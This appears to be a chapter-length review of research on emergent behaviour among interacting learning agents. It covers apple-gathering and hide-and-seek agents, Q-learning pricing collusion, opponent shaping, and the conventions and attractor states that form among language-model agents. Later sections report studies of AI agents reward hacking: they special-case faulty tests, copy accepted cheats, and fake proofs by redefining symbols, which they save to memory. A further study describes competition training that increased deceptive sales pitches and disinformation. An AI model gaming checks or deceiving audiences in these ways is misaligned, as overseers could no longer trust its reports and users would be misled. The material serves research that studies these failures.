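In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to collect apples on a grid. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and grew back after a delay. Either agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no reward. Each agent used its own neural network to estimate Q and treated the other agent as part of its environment.

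After 40 million steps, the agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, they fired less, because one agent couldn't pick apples as fast as they grew back, so it gained nothing by removing its rival. The reward for an apple was the same in every case, so aggression was an intermediate aim that scarcity made worthwhile.

In a second game, two wolves chase their prey. When one touches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. To compare the games, Leibo and colleagues had cooperative and uncooperative agents play each other and recorded the average payoffs. Both games could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a forecast based on the payoff table would be the same for both.

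But larger neural networks made the gatherers more aggressive and the wolves more cooperative. Leibo's team attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A more capable learner may therefore become more or less cooperative, depending on which behaviour is harder. In both games, agents that cared more about the future cooperated less. *SocialJax* (2025) provides a set of similar games for testing new learning methods.

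### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, hiders get a reward of 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Agents can grab objects or lock them in place, but get no reward for doing so.

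At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. Then new strategies appeared:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
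| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

An agent can ride a box because it can push itself along even when it isn't touching the floor, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. Baker and colleagues had built this world and written the reward, so they knew all the rules and both agents' goals, but they still didn't forecast this behavior and expected the locked ramps to be the last stage.

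Each strategy was useful only because of the one before it. Without seekers, the hiders would score 1 at every step without touching a box, so further training would not favor building. The sequence also depended on the training set-up. Fewer stages appeared when the layout of the space varied less from game to game, and agents that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the stage of locking the ramps.

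### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Two learners that compete for profit can end up helping each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market for similar products. In every round, each program chooses one of 15 prices simultaneously with the other. The programs remember only the last round's prices, and each one's reward is its own profit. A unit costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

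The researchers measured success by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, the two pricing programs gained on average between 70% and 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. For example, if both programs charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 per round. Each would earn 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly, so the gain is 87% of that difference.

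Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it choose freely again. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases both returned to their usual prices after five to seven rounds. A program that drops its price from 1.78 to 1.58 earns 0.353 in that round instead of 0.322. But its rival then drops to about 1.54, and the first program's total profit, with later rounds counting for slightly less, is 3% to 4% lower. More than 95% of price cuts were unprofitable.

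After a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Prices that were simply returning to their earlier level would not fall further first, so the response looks like punishment. When the programs had no memory, or gave little weight to future profit, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Giving more weight to the future made the apple gatherers more aggressive, but here it makes the threat of punishment effective.

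The programs couldn't send each other messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. In 92% of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from each of the 225 possible price combinations. These prices therefore fit the definition of an emergent target well, since neither program's reward specifies them and neither program can maintain them alone. They are hard to predict exactly because different pairs settled on different prices, and some cycled among several. The average gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

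### Evidence from real markets, and doubts

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Stations without local competitors did not increase their margins after adopting it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28% where both stations had adopted the software and did not change where only one had.

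This is the pattern one would expect from collusion, but price records can't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or kept prices up in some other way.

The strongest doubts concern Q-learning itself. At mid-range settings in the tests by Calvano's team, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds. That is about 590 days if prices change every minute, and over 2,300 years if they change daily. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Competitors would also have to start at the same moment with the same algorithm and settings, and keep using it even though another pricing rule would do better. Den Boer and his colleagues argue that agreeing on all that would probably take an explicit cartel. They are more worried about software designed to collude.

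In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, two programs that take turns setting prices settle into collusion if they have few prices to choose from, but increasingly into uneven cycles above the competitive level if they have many. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) points out that none of the algorithms shown to collude had been proved to converge. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), however, reports that Q-learning programs still collude when demand keeps changing, as long as they can observe it.

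People can also keep prices high without talking. To test whether programs do it more, Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared the two in the same simulated market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three, programs weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

Language models may avoid the problem of slow learning, because their training already gives them some information about pricing. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on language models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. A forecast of how such agents will behave may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the learning rule.

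### Learning to influence another learner

The agents described so far treat their rivals as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent also takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected long-run rewards. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

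V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

This is its reward after the other agent has taken one learning step of size η. For small steps, the change adds a correction to the ordinary slope:

η × (effect of θ₂ on V₁) × (effect of θ₁ on the slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

The first bracket measures how much agent 1's reward depends on agent 2's policy. The second measures how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns. A similar product explained why a small bias raised a firm's profit in the duopoly. In the xy game, the correction pulls both learners towards zero, so with small enough steps they spiral inwards instead of outwards.

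Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p if agent 2 has just cooperated, and with probability q if agent 2 has just defected. By cooperating, agent 2 loses 1 now and gains an average of 2(p − q) in the next round. With the experiment's discount factor, γ = 0.96, cooperating is worthwhile only if p − q is above about 0.52. If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, the difference is that large about one time in nine, so agent 2 will usually learn to defect.

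A naive agent 1 treats agent 2's policy as fixed, so its updates include no benefit from rewarding agent 2 for cooperating. A LOLA agent's updates do include this benefit, because a larger p − q steers agent 2's learning towards cooperation, which raises agent 1's payoff by 2 per round. The value of p − q is largest when p is 1 and q is 0, which is tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

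Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time and earned an average reward of −1.06 per round, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. The method contains no instruction to reciprocate, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

### When both agents do it

Choosing a learning method is itself a game. These are the average rewards per round, with agent 1's first:

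| | Agent 2 naive | Agent 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| Agent 1 uses LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA whatever the other agent does, and both agents do best when both use it. The duopoly's biases also spread because they were profitable, but they left both firms poorer. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version of LOLA that expects its opponent to use LOLA. It scored only −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, so the extra level of reasoning brought no gain. They left open whether quite different methods could exploit LOLA.

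When two LOLA agents are paired, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because they try to shape their opponent's learning without adapting to its attempts to shape theirs. As a result, the pair may move away from a stable solution they had already reached. *LOQA* (2024) lists several fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable rule.

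LOLA also needs to know the other agent's policy parameters. In a harder game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to those parameters picked their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

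More recent agents can learn to cooperate without any built-in model of how others learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used sequence models, networks that can use the history of play to adapt to an opponent during a match. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple opponents with random strategies, without being told which kind it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When they trained only against another learner, or knew from the start whom they were playing, they ended up defecting.

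Weis and colleagues found that facing random opponents teaches an agent to work out who it is playing and adapt within the match. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, in which a rival makes cooperation the agent's best reply but keeps the larger share of the payoff. When the researchers froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. But when two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training moved both towards full cooperation.

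If only one side can shape the other, the result may be much worse for the side being shaped. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained one language-model agent to influence another's learning. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly cut it again. The opponent ended up earning 0.1 per round, less than if both had always defected. By contrast, a naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner. An agent that is being shaped may therefore gain or lose.

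### Selfish learning under selection

An agent can also influence a selfish partner without predicting how it learns. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021), a selfish learner repeatedly compares its strategy with a slightly different one and switches if that would raise its own payoff. In a repeated game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating.

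The researchers compared this with a rule that considers both players' payoffs. If one player is doing much better than the other, the learner mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap. If their payoffs are nearly equal, it mostly accepts changes that raise the total. One such learner in a pair was usually enough to make both players cooperate, even when the other player was selfish.

Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. If the partner exploits this, it earns more than the learner, and the learner's fairness objective makes it cooperate less. The learner eventually finds a strategy that cooperates mainly in return for cooperation, and the selfish partner then does best by cooperating too. The learner needs both objectives. In simulations, a learner that optimized only for the total was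 exploited, while one that optimized only for fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete under replicator dynamics. If selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After about 60 or more, the other rule took over even if only one in a thousand individuals started with it. In the earlier models where preferences evolve, an unselfish goal often helps because rivals can see it. Here the partner doesn't need to see the goal and only has to react to the learner's strategy, although the learner must know both payoffs.

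Selfish learning is unstable in some games, but it can survive in those where two selfish learners already reach the highest possible total payoff, even if they share it unfairly. The study tested selfish learning against only a few alternatives, so it doesn't show which learning rule would win if any rule could appear.

An experiment suggests that some people also weigh fairness. Participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either a generous or an extortionate program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Cooperating every time would have earned them the most in either case. Their cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program but stayed near a third against the extortionate one. Extortion works on a partner that only maximizes its own payoff, but people were apparently willing to lose money rather than accept an unfair split.

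### Harmless goals that fail together

Agents can also harm each other without any conflict between their goals. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) considers agents that each optimize a metric, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A metric that guides an agent well when it acts alone may guide it badly when other agents act too.

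In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls its own variable and tries to make it larger. All of them benefit as the total grows, until it passes a threshold and the benefit turns into a loss. Suppose the threshold is 100 and each agent raises its variable to 25. With four agents, the total is 100 and everyone gets 100. If a fifth agent does the same, the total is 125 and everyone gets −125. Each agent can see only its own variable, which has gone up as intended, and a test of any one agent alone would find nothing wrong. Manheim calls this accidental steering. His example is fishing fleets in separate regions that together cause the fish population to collapse.

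Agents with exactly the same goal can also waste resources by competing with each other. Suppose two laboratories want to cure the same disease, and each has 10 units of money. They share some equipment in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half the equipment and has 9 left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left.

Manheim argues that such failures are hard to avoid because every agent relies on a simplified model of the world. The world includes other agents that are modelling the first one, so its model always leaves something out. He suggests that making each agent optimize less hard can help prevent accidental failures but doesn't protect an agent from a rival that exploits it. His models show that these failures can happen but don't estimate how often.

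His definition covers only cases in which an agent's behaviour leaves it worse off because of what others do. That includes gatherers that spend their time shooting each other instead of picking apples, but not pricing programs that learn to collude, because both programs earn more while their customers pay higher prices.

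## Language-model agents that influence one another

A reinforcement-learning agent changes when training adjusts its policy. An agent built on a language model can also change in the middle of a task, because it is directed partly by text. A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Developers train its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and then usually leave them fixed. To make an agent, they put instructions at the start of the text and let the model use tools, such as running code. Whatever happens next, including messages from other agents, is added to the same text, so another agent can redirect it by writing something it reads.

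An agent's "goal" could mean the instruction it was given, its trained disposition (what its weights make it likely to do across many different texts), or the outcome it works towards in a particular situation. These can differ even when nobody's interests conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximize their group's total revenue and could send each other useful information without losing anything themselves, but some still withheld or delayed it.

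This complicates the test of switching one system off. When an experimenter removes the other agent, its words stay in the text and may still affect the remaining agent. The experimenter can continue the conversation without the other agent and also start a fresh copy of the model with only the original instructions. If a new behaviour persists in the old conversation but is absent in the fresh copy, the held goal has changed for that conversation only, and the trained disposition is unchanged.

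### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it gave a test input special treatment, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

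Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat.

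In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that left the rule against cheating in place but explained that the automatic check would accept code if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

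Other models also responded to a single accepted cheat, by different amounts:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The effect of another agent's work therefore depends heavily on how the model reading it was trained to behave.

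Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see code that passes the faulty test.

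A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted". Two warnings also worked better than one. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code. After three rounds, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents had risen from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network, so this last comparison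 is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments with planted records.

### What remains after the cheat is gone

Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record to see whether the cheating would continue. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The weights did not change, so most of the effect came from the earlier conversation. In the networks, where no cheat was labeled as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

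Starting a fresh agent helps less if it inherits a memory or a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic checker still accepted the proof. The agent saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake ones.

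The technology site tbreak reports that the group had genuinely solved 37 problems before this, and that the trick then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents opposed it by checking the fakes, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part. They outnumbered the agents that used the trick, but they had no tools for removing a false proof. The platform's rules determined the outcome, as the rules of artificial-life worlds often did.

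It is harder to tell how much the agents in a case like this influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a similar incident, in which agents found exploits on a message board, and points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoids this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat.

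### How a population settles on a name

Agents can also influence each other when they are all rewarded for agreeing. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five meetings, and nobody had told it that it belonged to a population. Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 also settled on a single letter.

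All the letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others. The researchers examined this with just two letters, Q and M. They first asked agents with no history to choose. Later, they started populations that all used one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other, to find out how many it took to change the convention:

| Model | Agents with no history choosing M | Populations settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
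|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The three Llama models show a strong collective bias that agents without a history do not show. The evidence for Claude is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while overturning M in a Llama 2 population required two thirds of its members to be committed.

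The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. When a Llama 3.1 agent plays M and then Q, and fails to match its partner both times, it chooses M next 85% of the time. When it plays Q and then M and fails both times, it chooses Q next only 45% of the time. These percentages would be equal if the agent were unbiased. So a single agent has a bias, but a test with an empty history can't detect it. To predict what a population will do, researchers need to test one agent with the kinds of history it would get from interacting with other agents.

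The agents' goal of scoring points by matching never changed. Consensus on any letter satisfies that goal, so the interactions only determined which letter the agents settled on. An old convention also has no permanent effect, because an agent's memory holds only its last five meetings. Ashery and colleagues built each population from copies of a single model, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. Populations that mix newer models may behave differently.

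### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given no task, just open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved to effusive thanks and spiritual or poetic language, and by 30 turns most were exchanging thoughts about cosmic unity, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

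The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. When two copies of Claude could end their conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before reaching the state.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions a possible explanation, credited to Scott Alexander, in which each copy replies a little more positively than its partner and the effect compounds. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the conversation would be 17 times as effusive after 30 turns. The two booksellers' prices on Amazon rose in much the same way. Bowman and Fish, both Anthropic researchers, discussed the behaviour in *Claude Finds God* but could only guess at its cause.

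This could be an emergent target that belongs to the pair, or a tendency that both copies have from training and that the pairing amplifies. Later models offer a way to distinguish these explanations. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Claude Mythos Preview's. The endings also changed, with the blissful state appearing in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended by trading single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish.

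If pairing alone produced the spiritual theme, the theme should have appeared in every generation. Training therefore seems to supply the theme, and the exchange of messages amplifies it. This doesn't completely rule out an emergent target, because a pair could have one that depends on its members' training. A direct test would be to insert a message about, say, tax law near the end of a conversation and see whether the two copies drift back to the theme. Either way, a fresh copy starts without the earlier conversation, so the drift doesn't change its trained disposition.

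### Opposite sides of a debate

Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Each pair debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one agent instructed to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The researchers converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, so that similar replies had similar lists. They then compared where each model's replies ended up when it debated a copy of itself and when it debated another model.

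When paired with a copy of itself, each model tended to finish in its own region of this space, even when both agents had a neutral role instead of a side to defend. When two different models were paired, each moved towards the other's usual region, but often by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted its partners strongly and moved little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to move. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself.

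One measure used to show that the regions are separate is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between the two sets always includes the spread within each, so the score can't fall below 1. Two sets that overlapped completely would score 2 if they were equally spread out, and four of the eight models in the comparison scored less than that. Repeated runs returned to similar regions, which is better evidence of separation.

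An agent can also adopt its opponent's style and still argue its own side. The change in behaviour seen while a partner is present therefore isn't evidence that either agent has given up its assigned goal.

### When two agents want the same thing

Conflicts over who gets something are easier to score. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studies teams of agents that have to divide up a set of goals. When two or more agents choose the same goal, each separately decides who should have it, without negotiating. If their answers match, the chosen agent keeps the goal and the others yield. If their answers differ, a random draw can decide.

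Tests of seven models produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of which involved two agents. With five of the models, agents reached agreement in the first round in more than 90% of their conflicts. Agents using Gemma 4 12B had the highest rate, 99%, and never needed a random draw. With every model, teams finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than when a fixed rule gave the goal to the agent with the lowest number, though some individual trials took longer. Teams using either of the two Llama models still finished later on average than teams following a simple "greedy" method with no language model.

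Yielding was usually easy here because the agents were on the same team. An agent that gave up one goal could take another and still help the team finish. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how agents working for rival companies would behave. The dispute over false proofs was closer to a real conflict of aims, and the agents who objected did not get their way.

### Training to win an audience

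In all these experiments, agents influence each other through text while their weights stay fixed. Competition can also change the weights if developers train a model on the outputs that succeed. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred.

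The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new items, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons, and the other columns show the percentage of messages with the problem before and after training.

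| Problem | Qwen's gain | Qwen before and after | Llama's gain | Llama before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 3.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 4.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 7.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

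Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a model pitching a watch case claimed it was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. As with the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, nobody had asked for the harmful behaviour, which was a side effect of training for something else.

The most quoted figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the same task, Llama produced less disinformation after training. The abstract also combines some results from different training methods or models. It links a 6.3% gain in sales to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the results tables the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with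 Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

The pattern also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models still became more populist and misrepresented products more often. But on average, election disinformation didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning hardly any more comparisons, so deception may not be what makes a message win. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change comes from competition and how much from the extra training.

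Of these studies, this one has the best evidence of a lasting change in a model. The trained models produced the extra falsehoods on items they hadn't seen before, so removing the rival or starting a new conversation wouldn't undo the effect. The models were still instructed to be truthful, but training had made them less inclined to follow that instruction.

The gain in persuasion also carried over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But the participants only chose between descriptions. A real customer who receives a watch case that isn't made of silicone can return it and leave a bad review, so El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might produce less deception.
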